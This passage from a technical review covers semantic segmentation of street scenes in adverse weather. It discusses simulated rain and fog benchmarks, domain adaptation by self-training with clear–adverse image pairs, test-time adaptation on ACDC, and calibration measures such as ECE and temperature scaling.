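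The software draws the nearer drops one by one. A physical simulation calculates where each drop falls while the shutter is open, and the software picks a matching image from a library of rain streaks. A drop gathers light from 165 degrees, like a tiny wide-angle lens. This is far more than the camera sees, so the software has to estimate the light outside the frame to get the drop's brightness right. It then blurs drops that would be out of focus and restores the picture's average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

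Halder and colleagues asked 35 people to rate how realistic the rain looked in real photographs and simulated images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.78, the new simulation method 0.57 and the best earlier one 0.41. They then ran six segmentation networks on Cityscapes and six object detectors on KITTI in 15 conditions, which included clear weather and fog. Performance fell by around 60% for segmentation and 15% for detection.

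HRNet lost 44% of its Cityscapes score on ACDC's real rain, and that loss includes the change of camera and streets. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but the simulated weather seems harsher. A summary figure like 60% also depends on which rainfall rates it includes, and the paper is inconsistent about what counts as normal, introducing 100 mm per hour as a typical autumn shower but later classing anything above 50 as heavy.

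The simulated streets also stay dry. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, an extension of the same project, that the physical method leaves out wetness, reflections and clouds. The simulation has no drops on the windshield either, so it lacks both suspected causes of the errors in ACDC's rain images. Its results show that falling drops and haze can seriously degrade performance on their own, but not that they cause the errors in ACDC.

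Tremblay and colleagues added the wet look by passing clear-weather images through a generative adversarial network (GAN), then drew physically simulated rain on top. In a GAN, one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, in this case photographs of rainy scenes.

Using a GAN gives up some control. Halder and colleagues had avoided GANs because nothing guarantees that the generated weather obeys physics and because the amount of rain is hard to set. The labels also become less reliable, because a GAN redraws every pixel and may change the objects along with the weather, whereas a drawn streak only covers part of a car. One remedy that Tremblay and colleagues cite is to require semantic consistency between the original and the translated image. They used their own combined method to test only object detection and depth estimation, so their 60%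 drop in segmentation still comes from rain drawn over images of dry streets.

Training on rendered rain helped in real rain. On rainy scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset that marks rain but not its intensity, Halder and colleagues improved segmentation by 35%, and the 2020 paper reports 37%. Both gains are relative to the original performance, so a 35% improvement would take a network from 20% to 27%, or from 40% to 54%.

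### How well simulated results predict real ones

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They scored about 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023), all trained on Cityscapes. Each was tested on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 simulated corruptions at severity 3. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 would mean that the simulated scores predict the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

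| Simulated corruption | Real ACDC images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

None of the 15 corruptions imitates rain, so that ACDC condition has no counterpart.

The table in Agnihotri and colleagues' paper only partly supports their conclusion, drawn from its first row, that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers needn't go out to photograph shifted conditions. The simulated score accounts for 75% of the differences between networks in snow, but only 12% in fog and 7% at night, as measured by the squared correlation. With about 26 networks, the 95% interval for the fog correlation runs from roughly zero to 0.65, so the fog filter may predict nothing.

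It is also odd that frost, an overlay of ice crystals, predicts real fog better than simulated fog does, although with so few networks this could be chance. One explanation is that the high correlations mostly reflect the networks' general quality, since a modern network tends to beat a U-Net on any damaged image, whether or not the damage resembles the weather. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well scores on clean images predict the ACDC results, so it is hard to tell how much the corruptions improve the prediction.

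The weak result for night is easier to understand, because changing the brightness of a daytime photograph doesn't add headlights, lit windows or a black sky. The fog filter works on the flat image and ignores distance, so it doesn't obscure distant pedestrians more than near ones, as real fog does.

Losses in simulated and real weather can differ in size even when they are highly correlated. In Kamann and Rother's tests, every network scored at least 21 points lower in simulated snow than in simulated fog. On ACDC, none of the source-only networks of 2021 differed by more than seven points between the two conditions, and DeepLabv2 scored higher in snow than in fog. A developer could use the snow filter to choose between two networks, but not to decide whether snow or fog needs more work.

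Two of the older networks can also be compared in simulated and real fog. PSPNet's clean score is ten points above DilatedNet's, but both score about 34% in simulated fog. On the real fog of Foggy Driving, PSPNet reached 24.0%, while Dilation10, a network of the DilatedNet type, reached 34.9%. The simulation showed a weakness in PSPNet that was not visible in its clean score, but understated it by about ten points. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different trained versions of the networks.

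The best thickness for the training fog also differs between simulated and real test images. On simulated images, Dilation10 performed well in any fog no thicker than the fog it had trained on, which favours training on thick fog. On the real photographs in Foggy Driving, training with the thicker fog (β = 0.02) gave 36.1%, compared with 37.8% for β = 0.01. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that these photographs mostly show light or medium fog. If so, choosing the best β requires information about the local weather that a simulation can't provide.

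Simulated weather has therefore worked better for training than for testing. Training on it improved scores in real fog and rain, even though the simulated fog was uniform and the simulated rain left the streets dry. Images can improve training without being realistic enough for a useful test, which has to predict how much accuracy networks lose in real weather, or at least how they rank.

### WeatherProof's real pairs

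*WeatherProof* (Gella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a controlled comparison using real photographs instead of simulated weather. It takes pairs of images from two earlier collections, GT-RAIN and WeatherStream, that show almost the same scene in clear and in bad weather. One set of labels fits both images of a pair, so any difference in score comes almost entirely from the weather. ACDC's pairs don't match closely enough for this. WeatherProof has 147,800 images for training and 26,200 for testing.

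Segmentation accuracy can drop only modestly in bad weather when a network has trained on bad-weather images. A Swin transformer trained on WeatherProof had an IoU of 62.8% for snow-covered ground in clear weather and 58.3% in bad weather. A network trained only on clear images would probably lose more.

Many of the pairs show several effects at once, especially rain with fog and snow with fog. Gella and colleagues ran the InternImage network on the test pairs and found that the gap between clear and adverse scores was typically larger for these combinations than for a single effect. ACDC's separate scores for rain and fog may therefore understate how much performance drops when the two occur together.

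The pairs control for the scene only within each comparison. The places photographed in rain and fog aren't the places photographed in rain alone, and some may be harder to segment. Part of what looks like rain with fog may also be heavier rain. Gella and colleagues note that small, distant drops can look like haze, which fits Halder and colleagues' estimate that nearly all drops are too small to fill a pixel.

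If mixed weather is the problem, giving a network an estimate of the mixture might help. Gella and colleagues made this estimate with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and fed it into InternImage. The score on WeatherProof's adverse images rose from 46.5% to 51.2%. A version with extra parameters but no information from CLIP reached 47.3%, so the extra parameters explain little of the gain. However, the network also receives CLIP's description of the whole image, which may help for reasons unrelated to weather.

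The same method was also trained and tested on ACDC without its night images. The paper reports the largest gain in fog and attributes it to the mixed effects in foggy scenes, but that gain is measured against the older HRNet. Compared with InternImage without the guidance, the method gained 8.1 points in snow, 4.8 in fog and 4.2 in rain, so fog doesn't stand out.

WeatherProof's ten classes include tree, building, road, stone and three kinds of terrain, but no people or vehicles. Its near-perfect pairs depend on scenes where little moves, so they are poorly suited to measuring how weather hides pedestrians. Cityscapes images with simulated fog and ACDC's imperfect pairs are better suited to that.

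## What training on unlabelled adverse images recovers

The first tests of unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) on ACDC were discouraging. Sakaridis and colleagues used eight methods to adapt DeepLabv2 from Cityscapes to all four ACDC conditions at once. The source-only network scored 38.0%, and six of the eight methods lowered that score. CLAN raised it by one point and FDA raised it to 45.7%. FDA's gain closed less than half the gap to the oracle's 55.3%, and its score was slightly below what the same network achieved with 100 labelled ACDC images.

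The class scores show that the methods failed in different ways:

| IoU, % | Pole | Traffic sign | Sky | Bus | Bicycle | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 19.7 | 27.7 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| AdaptSegNet | 4.3 | 9.7 | 38.2 | 30.6 | 33.9 | 33.4 |
| ADVENT | 9.3 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 34.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| MRNet | 20.4 | 45.4 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 37.4 | 36.1 |
| CRST | 30.2 | 34.1 | 76.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 32.8 |
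| FDA | 28.6 | 44.9 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 39.5 | 45.7 |
| Oracle | 33.9 | 49.5 | 92.5 | 41.1 | 44.2 | 55.3 |

AdaptSegNet lost most poles and traffic signs, and MRNet lost nearly all the sky. CRST recognised the sky much better than the source-only network but missed most buses and bicycles.

### Why methods developed on game images failed

All eight methods came from research on adapting networks trained on computer-generated streets, such as frames from the game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA5), to Cityscapes. Cityscapes photographs were taken in clear daytime conditions, so the objects are visible even if they look different from those in the game. In ACDC, darkness or fog partly hides some objects.

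AdaptSegNet and ADVENT use adversarial training. A second network is trained to classify whether an output came from a source image or a target image, and the segmentation network is trained to make the two indistinguishable. It can do this by producing label maps that look like ordinary streets, even if individual objects are mislabelled. Adversarial training may be enough when objects are easy to see, but it does little to help the network classify a black area as sky or building.

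FDA changes the overall brightness and colours of the Cityscapes images so that they resemble the target images. The outlines stay the same, so the human labels remain correct. That is a likely reason FDA did better, although Sakaridis and colleagues didn't test the causes separately.

Adapting a separate network to each condition produced larger gains overall, so mixing the four conditions was part of the problem. With separate networks, AdaptSegNet gained 4.5 points in rain but lost 4.9 in snow, where only FDA improved on the source-only score.

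The team ran every method with its default settings, which other researchers had chosen for game images. The 2021 results therefore show how poorly these methods transferred to a new problem without adjustment, and better settings might have helped.

### Self-training step by step

Most later methods use self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe the usual form. (VFM stands for vision foundation model.)

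The simplest version trains a network on the labelled source images, freezes it and uses it to label every target image once. For each pixel, the pseudo-label is the class with the highest probability:

ŷ = argmax over k of f(x)ₖ

Here f(x)ₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k. A new network then trains on the source images with their true labels and on the target images with these pseudo-labels. Any mistakes in the pseudo-labels remain throughout training.

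Modern methods keep updating the pseudo-labels. They use two copies of the network, a student that trains in the normal way and a teacher that supplies the pseudo-labels. After each training step, the teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

With α = 0.999, for example, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step, and the influence of any one version of the student halves after about 690 steps. The teacher is an average of many recent versions of the student, so a single bad update hardly affects it.

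The next step is to give less weight to images that confuse the teacher. The weight q is the share of pixels for which the teacher's highest probability exceeds a threshold τ:

q = (pixels with a highest probability above τ) / (all pixels)

If the teacher's confidence exceeds the threshold at 600 of an image's 1,000 pixels, q is 0.6. This weight applies to every pixel in the image, including the 400 that don't exceed the threshold.

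Masked consistency makes the student's task harder by blanking out patches of the target image and training it to predict the teacher's pseudo-labels for the full image. To label the hidden patches, the student has to use their surroundings, for instance by inferring a hidden piece of sidewalk from the kerb on either side. This is useful training for adverse images, in which fog or darkness hides parts of the scene.

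The student minimises the sum of these losses:

L = L_source + q λ₁ L_target + q λ₂ L_masked + λ₃ L_features

The first three terms measure how far the student's predictions are from the true labels or pseudo-labels. The last term keeps the student's features close to those of the pre-trained backbone, so that the student retains what the backbone learned from a broader collection of images. The values of λ set the balance between the terms.

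Englert and colleagues compared simple and modern versions of pseudo-labelling on the same DINOv2-based network, adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes. The source-only network scored 71.8%, one round of fixed pseudo-labels raised this to 73.6%, and the modern method reached 79.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the additions to basic pseudo-labelling. The target images were clear, so the gains may differ at night or in fog.

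Many methods also mix the two domains by cutting the pixels of some classes out of a Cityscapes image and pasting them, with their true labels, onto an adverse one. The student then trains on a correctly labelled bus or bicycle in a foggy street, even if the teacher never detects one there.

### How a confident error reinforces itself

Suppose the teacher gives a pixel of black night sky a 70% probability of being building and a 25% probability of being sky. The pseudo-label is simply building, which discards the 25% for sky. If the student starts with the same probabilities, its loss for that pixel is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. Raising the probability of building to 95% lowers the loss to 0.05, so training makes the student's wrong prediction more confident. The teacher's weights then move toward the student's.

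Confidence weighting can make the teacher's labelling errors more harmful. Suppose the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.95 for 500 of the 1,000 pixels in a night image, and another 300 pixels are black sky that it labels as building with 70% confidence. At first, q, the share of pixels above the threshold, is 0.5. Once training has pushed those 300 pixels past the threshold, q rises to 0.8, and the image has more influence on the student. Training on the Cityscapes images can't correct the error, because the sky in them is bright.

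The published scores suggest that self-training does produce errors on this scale. DAFormer, a self-training method from 2022, uses the same MiT-B5 backbone as the largest SegFormer. *BTSeg* reports scores of 84.2% on sky and 85.7% on road for a SegFormer trained only on Cityscapes. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists DAFormer at 45.8% on sky and 56.9% on road, even though it had trained on ACDC's images.

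Four other adapted networks in their table have similarly low scores for both classes. The most likely explanation is that the networks labelled large areas of sky as road, which would add false positives to road and false negatives to sky. Li and colleagues saw the same confusion in their own network when they trained it without ICM. The scores pool all four conditions, so they don't show in which conditions DAFormer made its mistakes.

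### From day through twilight to night

Self-training works best when the first pseudo-labels are mostly right, which is unlikely if a daytime network starts with night images. GCMA and MGCDA, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2019 and 2020, therefore adapt in stages. A network trained on Cityscapes first labels twilight images, which are still bright enough for it to be fairly accurate. It then trains on those labels and on Cityscapes images altered to look like twilight. After this training, it labels the night images, and the process repeats. Both methods also use the matching daytime images to correct the predictions.

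GCMA, trained with Dark Zurich's unlabelled images, scored 42.9% on ACDC's night images, compared with 29.0% for the source-only RefineNet. It also gained 10.5 points in snow, 6.0 in fog and 5.4 in rain, none of which appeared in its training as a separate condition. Dark Zurich and ACDC were recorded with the same camera model in the same country, so some of these gains probably come from adapting to the camera and the streets.

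MGCDA added a correction based on scene geometry but did worse than GCMA on ACDC, scoring 48.9% over all conditions against GCMA's 53.4%, and 40.8% at night. Training it on ACDC's own image pairs gave almost the same overall score, 48.7%. Sakaridis and colleagues note that this beats FDA's 45.7%. However, MGCDA's network started at 43.7%, so it gained only 5.0 points, while FDA gained 7.7 from a lower starting score.

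DANNet, another method that used Cityscapes and Dark Zurich, reached 47.6% on ACDC's night images. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the twilight stage, because the methods differ in several other ways. Later methods mostly replaced that stage with a more direct use of the clear images.

### Correcting pseudo-labels with the matched clear image

If a network can recognise the sky by day, its prediction for the daytime photograph can correct the pseudo-labels for the same place at night. The two photographs don't line up exactly, so Refign, a 2023 method by Bruggemann and colleagues, first warps the daytime view into position. Its alignment network estimates how far each point has moved and how reliable each match is.

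In simplified form, the corrected prediction is a weighted average:

p = (1 − m) p_adverse + m p_clear

The weight m should be high where the alignment is reliable and the prediction for the adverse image is uncertain. For the black-sky pixel above, p_adverse is 70% building and 25% sky. Suppose the aligned daytime prediction is 97% sky and 2% building. With m = 0.5, the average is 61% sky and 36% building, so the pseudo-label changes from building to sky. Any m above about a third would change it.

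The method is less reliable where the scene has changed or has little texture. A pedestrian in the night image may be missing from the daytime one, and a correction could replace her with the road behind her. The alignment network usually gives moving objects low confidence, which limits this risk. *BTSeg* reports that the network's confidence is also low on sky and road, where self-training can go badly wrong, because they have few distinctive points to match. Refign nevertheless raised DAFormer's score from 45.8% to 95.7% on sky and from 56.9% to 89.5% on road.

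CMA, a method from the same group, uses the pairs to train the features directly. It applies contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of matching places in the clear and adverse images and pushes apart those of different places. This requires a stored collection of non-matching examples.

*BTSeg* avoids that collection by using a loss called Barlow Twins. The network summarises each image as a list of numbers, and the software calculates the correlation Cᵢⱼ between number i for the clear images and number j for their adverse partners over a batch of pairs. The loss is

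L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first part makes each number respond to the scene the same way in clear and adverse weather. The second part stops different numbers from carrying the same information. The network also learns segmentation from the clear images and their predicted labels.

On ACDC's test images, Refign scored 65.5%, CMA 69.1% and *BTSeg* 70.5%, all with the MiT-B5 backbone. In *BTSeg*'s validation tests, adding the Barlow Twins loss raised the score from 58.3% to 64.2%, and aligning the images added only 1.3 points more. The loss summarises a whole image, so small misalignments affect it less than they affect a method that copies labels from pixel to pixel.

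These gains carry over to other places and cameras. On ACG, the mixed test set of fog, rain, snow and night images, the Cityscapes-trained SegFormer scored 40.2%, while *BTSeg* reached 51.8% after adapting to ACDC. The gain of about 11 points is the same as on ACDC, so it can't come mainly from learning Swiss streets. On the night images, the score rose from 28.0% to 40.2%, but the model is still very inaccurate.

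Image pairs are a form of weak supervision, because somebody has to drive each route again in good weather. Some pairs also match too poorly to use. *BTSeg* discarded 288 of the 1,600 training pairs, including 123 of the 400 in fog.

### The backbone and the adaptation method

HRDA, DAFormer's successor, processes a large view of the scene at low resolution and smaller parts at high resolution, so it can use the context of the whole street without losing poles and distant people. DAFormer and HRDA are both complete adaptation methods, although researchers who build on them often call them backbones. Their scores therefore already reflect the effect of self-training.

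The table shows mIoU on the ACDC test images. MiT-B5 refers to SegFormer and DAFormer, which share that backbone. HeuSCM and Ultra are methods from 2026.

| | DeepLabv2 | MiT-B5 | HRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 38.0 | 59.3 | n/a |
| Self-training without image pairs | n/a | 55.3 | 68.0 |
| Refign | 48.0 | 65.5 | 72.1 |
| CMA | 50.4 | 69.1 | n/a |
| HeuSCM | 58.7 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| Ultra | 58.6 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

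The score rose by 35 points from the source-only DeepLabv2 of 2021 to the best HRDA-based method of 2026. An unadapted SegFormer, trained on no adverse images, accounts for 21 of those points. The same SegFormer scored only 50.7% when trained on half-size images, so resolution also matters. The other 14 points come from adaptation and HRDA's way of combining resolutions, but the published scores don't separate the two effects.

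The full-resolution SegFormer, without any adaptation, did better than DAFormer, whose 55.3% was itself well above the 38.0% of 2021. Adaptation with image pairs clearly helps the SegFormer backbone, by 6 points for Refign and 11 for BTSeg.

Wang, Chen and colleagues built HeuSCM on Refign. It changes which classes the software cuts from Cityscapes and pastes onto adverse images. A small scheduling network ranks the classes during training and receives a reward when a class has similar features in both domains and differs clearly from the other classes. The reward gives extra weight to classes that the model segments poorly, so that the scheduler doesn't concentrate on the easy ones. However, the target features for "building" come from pixels that the model labels as building, so black sky mislabelled as building would count as part of that class.

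With HRDA, HeuSCM improves on Refign by 0.8 points on the test images. With DeepLabv2, the gain is 10.7 points, which brings the network above the 55.3% of its 2021 oracle, but the two methods are almost level on the validation images, at 56.1% and 55.8%. About half of the test gain comes from road and sky, on which Refign scored only 49.5% and 38.5% in the test but more than 90% in validation. The Refign network used in the test may have developed the road and sky error, while the one used in validation had not.

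Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra*, pair a segmentation network with one that restores the degraded image. Each network passes information to the other through a filter that estimates whether the information will help. For segmentation, the filter simulates one training step and checks whether the predictions become more certain and agree better with trusted pseudo-labels, though a confident mistake can pass both checks. With DAFormer, the complete method scored 65.6%, only 0.6 points more than training the two networks side by side.

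Ultra's 73.0% is the highest HRDA-based score in these comparisons, but it is only 0.1 points above HeuSCM's. That gap is much smaller than the variation between runs that Li and colleagues found for their own method. Wang, Li and colleagues cite HeuSCM but leave it out of their results table, where it would have had the highest test-image score among the methods built on DeepLabv2 and among those built on DAFormer.

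Both papers claim state-of-the-art results for adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC, but this is true only among the methods in their tables. WA2Net (73.8%) and ICM (75.7%) score higher, and foundation models trained without any adverse target images score higher still. HRDA-based methods have improved by less than one point since Refign in 2023.

Progress has also slowed on Dark Zurich, where scores are much lower. On its 50 validation images, HRDA scored 42.1%, and InforMS, a 2023 method that selects informative classes, raised this to 52.5%. HeuSCM and Ultra both reached 52.8%. Probably about a third of the pixels in this set are invalid, which may limit further gains.

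### Adapting while the car is driving

Test-time adaptation updates a network while it is in use. It needs neither target images in advance nor the original training data, which would suit a car that meets unexpected weather. The network must segment each new image before it can learn from it, and there are no labels to show whether the prediction was right.

*Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses a common test. A SegFormer trained on Cityscapes processes ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images in that order, one image at a time. It repeats the sequence twice, keeping what it has learned. The repetition shows whether errors accumulate, but a method can also improve in later rounds because it has already seen the images.

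TENT, an early method, minimises the entropy of the predictions:

−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes and low when one class dominates. Minimising it therefore raises the network's confidence in its most probable class, whether or not that class is correct. CoTTA (2022) instead uses a teacher and a student. When confidence on an image is low, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of the image to get a more stable pseudo-label.

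Lee and colleagues' own method, CoTICA, makes this choice separately for each class in each image. The threshold for a class is

τ = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × φ

where φ is the confidence that the top fifth of the pixels in that class reach. If φ is 0.70 for sky and 0.99 for building, the thresholds are 0.961 and 0.990. Pixels below the threshold get the averaged prediction. CoTICA also gives more weight in training to classes with low confidence.

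The table shows the average mIoU over the four conditions in the first and third rounds, calculated from the published scores, and the published mean of all three rounds. DePT and MoASE are other test-time methods.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| TENT | 56.7 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| DePT | 56.7 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| CoTTA | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
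| MoASE | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| CoTICA | 62.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 |

CoTICA gains more than seven points in rain and snow and about six in fog, but under four at night, where it reaches only 44%. Lee and colleagues show a night scene in which the unadapted network labels the sky as trees. If the confidence for such pixels is high enough, the method keeps the teacher's original prediction, and the error can spread as it does in ordinary self-training.

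A weak starting network makes test-time adaptation harder. When Lee and colleagues began with a network trained on GTA5, CoTTA lowered its average on ACDC from 37.7% to 35.8%, and CoTICA raised it by only two points. Gains were also small on SHIFT, a computer-generated dataset in which day turns gradually into night and clear weather into fog or rain. The unadapted network averaged 49.4% there and CoTICA 51.3%. Real weather often changes gradually, so results on ACDC, which switches suddenly between conditions, may overstate the benefit on the road.

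### Long runs and resets

Three rounds are too few to show how a network behaves after weeks of adaptation. Lee and colleagues also ran ten rounds on Cityscapes images with simulated brightness changes, fog, frost and snow. The first two columns below are again averages of the published condition scores.

| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, no adaptation | 37.2 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
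| DeepLabv3+, TENT | 54.6 | 29.9 | 42.9 |
| DeepLabv3+, EcoTTA | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| SegFormer, no adaptation | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| SegFormer, DAT | 61.5 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| SegFormer, SVDP | 61.8 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| SegFormer, CoTICA | 60.1 | 59.6 | 60.3 |

With DeepLabv3+, TENT gained 17 points in the first round but was 7 points below the unadapted network by the tenth. DAT and SVDP declined more slowly and stayed above the unadapted SegFormer.

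A simple remedy is to reload the original weights at regular intervals, such as after every round. Each round would then start from the same network and should score about the same as the first. TENT would average about 54.6%, within a point of EcoTTA, which was designed to stay stable over long runs. DAT and SVDP would average about 61.5% and 61.8%, both higher than CoTICA's 60.3%.

Lee and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so these averages are estimates, and they assume that the software can detect when a round ends. A car could reset its network each time it starts or after a fixed number of images, but it would lose any useful adaptation along with the errors. On ACDC, resetting CoTICA after every round would lower its average by about half a point, because its later rounds are slightly better than its first. Preventing a long decline is worth that small loss, and a new method should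 outperform an older one with resets before its extra complexity is considered justified.

The complexity also adds computing time. CoTICA's teacher averages its predictions over 14 altered copies of an image, and the student has to be updated as well. Lee and colleagues tried updating only a small set of added weights to save resources, but accuracy fell. They leave real-time use to future work.

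## Whether models signal their own failures

Self-training uses a network's confidence to choose which predictions to learn from, and a car's planning software could also use it to decide which predictions to act on. Suppose a network labels a pedestrian as road. If it gives road a probability of 97%, the planner has no reason to slow down. If it gives road 45% and person 40%, the label is still wrong and the IoU is the same, but the planner can brake early or check the radar. Sakaridis and colleagues added a test of confidence to ACDC with this case in mind.

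For a network's confidence to signal its failures, the network has to be right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Its confidence also has to be lower on wrong pixels than on right ones. A network can meet either requirement and still fail the other.

### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts pixels into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

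ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of pixels in bin m and n is the total number. A hypothetical network labels 1,000 pixels:

| Confidence | Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 93% | 5 points | 3.5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 4.0 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1.0 |

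The expected calibration error (ECE) is 8.5 points. The top confidence bin has the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy, but it also contains 49 wrong pixels with a confidence of around 98%, which a planner can't guard against.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful confidence map. A network that is right on 82% of pixels and gives every pixel a confidence of 82% has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. Large surfaces also dominate ECE, as they do pixel accuracy, so *DA-Cal* (2026), a study of calibration in adapted networks, balances the classes when it computes the score. Kirscher and colleagues also computed a version that weights pixels near object edges more heavily. For a single network on clean Cityscapes images, the ordinary ECE was 6.3 points and the edge-weighted ECE was 18.2.

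### Calibration from Cityscapes to ACDC

De Jorge and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes, IDD (a dataset of Indian roads) and ACDC. The older networks used ResNet, a convolutional backbone that was standard for years. The newer ones were three transformers (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers.

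From Cityscapes to ACDC, the mIoU error (100% minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the newer networks and tripled for the ResNets, while the calibration error grew about fortyfold for all of them. Newer designs were much more robust but no better calibrated, and accuracy and calibration showed no clear relationship on any of the three datasets. Binning the pixels differently, or using a measure that needs no bins, led to similar conclusions.

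The contrast between twofold and fortyfold exaggerates the difference, because both factors are relative to the best network on Cityscapes, where calibration errors are tiny. A network with an mIoU of 80% has an error of 20 points, which can't grow more than fivefold, while an ECE of half a point can grow fortyfold and reach only 20 points.

*Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2021) tested a Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv3+ on BDD100K, which mixes clear days with night, rain and snow. The model's ECE rose from 1.5 to 9.6 points, and its mIoU fell from 74.1% to 42.8%. A simple change in training, randomly varying the colours and contrast of the images, brought the ECE on BDD100K down to 5.1 and raised the mIoU to 49.1%.

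De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether misclassified pixels had lower confidence than correctly classified ones. They discarded pixels starting with the least confident and measured how quickly the errors disappeared, compared with a perfect ordering and a random one. The ResNets did better than the newer networks on Cityscapes, but the newer networks did better on ACDC. In bad weather, newer networks overstate their confidence about as much as older ones, but their confidence is a better guide to which pixels are wrong.

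### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides all the class scores of a pixel by the same number T before the softmax step:

p = softmax(z / T)

For three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 2 turns them into 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted labels and the mIoU don't change. Developers choose T on labelled images that the network didn't train on, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible.

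A temperature that suits clear images is usually too low for bad weather. With only two classes, a gap of g between their scores gives a confidence of

1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

A logit gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98% without temperature scaling. If pixels with this gap are right 95% of the time on clear days, the best temperature T is 1.36. If pixels with the same gap are right only 70% of the time at night, T would have to be 4.7. With the daytime T, the network still gives the night pixels a confidence of 95%, so its overconfidence shrinks only from 28 percentage points to 25.

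De Jorge and colleagues also found that a temperature tuned on Cityscapes improved calibration for every network on that dataset but brought only marginal relative gains on IDD and ACDC. They then sorted the calibration images into 16 groups by appearance and gave each group its own temperature. This helped only when the groups included images from the test domain, which a developer may not have.

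Local temperature scaling worked better. It uses a small extra network to predict a separate temperature for each pixel from the image and the class scores. Trained only on Cityscapes, it clearly lowered the calibration error on ACDC, and for some segmentation networks it beat a single temperature tuned on ACDC images. It also made confidence a much better guide to which pixels were wrong. A single temperature can hardly do this because it lowers all confidences together.

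Kirscher and colleagues got less encouraging results. They fitted several corrections on 50 clean Cityscapes images and tested them on images with simulated noise, blur, brightness changes, compression and haze. Their segmentation model was an ensemble of five networks, whose outputs they combined by averaging either the probabilities or the class scores.

| ECE, points | Clean | Mild damage | Strong damage |
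|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 4.4 | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| With temperature scaling | 1.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Averaged class scores | 5.8 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| With temperature scaling | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| With local temperature scaling | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

Scaling with a single temperature cut calibration error by roughly as many points on strongly damaged images as on clean ones, but the remaining error was five to six times as large on the damaged images. Local temperature scaling did no better, although Kirscher and colleagues' variant of it reduced the error to 6.3 under strong damage. These results may differ from those on ACDC because of the small calibration set, the ensemble or the artificial damage, which included no night scenes. Real weather is the more relevant test, but developers can't count on the large improvement that de Jorge and colleagues saw.

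Ensembles can improve calibration even without a correction, because the networks' predictions often differ where they are wrong. If three networks give a patch of black sky a 90% probability of being building and two give it 10%, the average is 58%. Cygert and colleagues combined five networks with different backbones and training colours. Their ensemble had an ECE of 1.1 points on BDD100K, while its members averaged 4.6. Kirscher and colleagues' five networks differed only in their random starting weights, which may be why averaging them left more of the calibration error. With either ensemble, the car has to run five networks on every frame.

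*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that calibrating a classifier with a single temperature works better under shift if the calibration set also includes images of unrelated things. About one unrelated image for every ten ordinary ones worked well, and the unrelated images didn't need to resemble the test data. The experiments gave one label to each whole image, so the method still needs testing on street-scene segmentation.

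### Uncertainty-aware IoU

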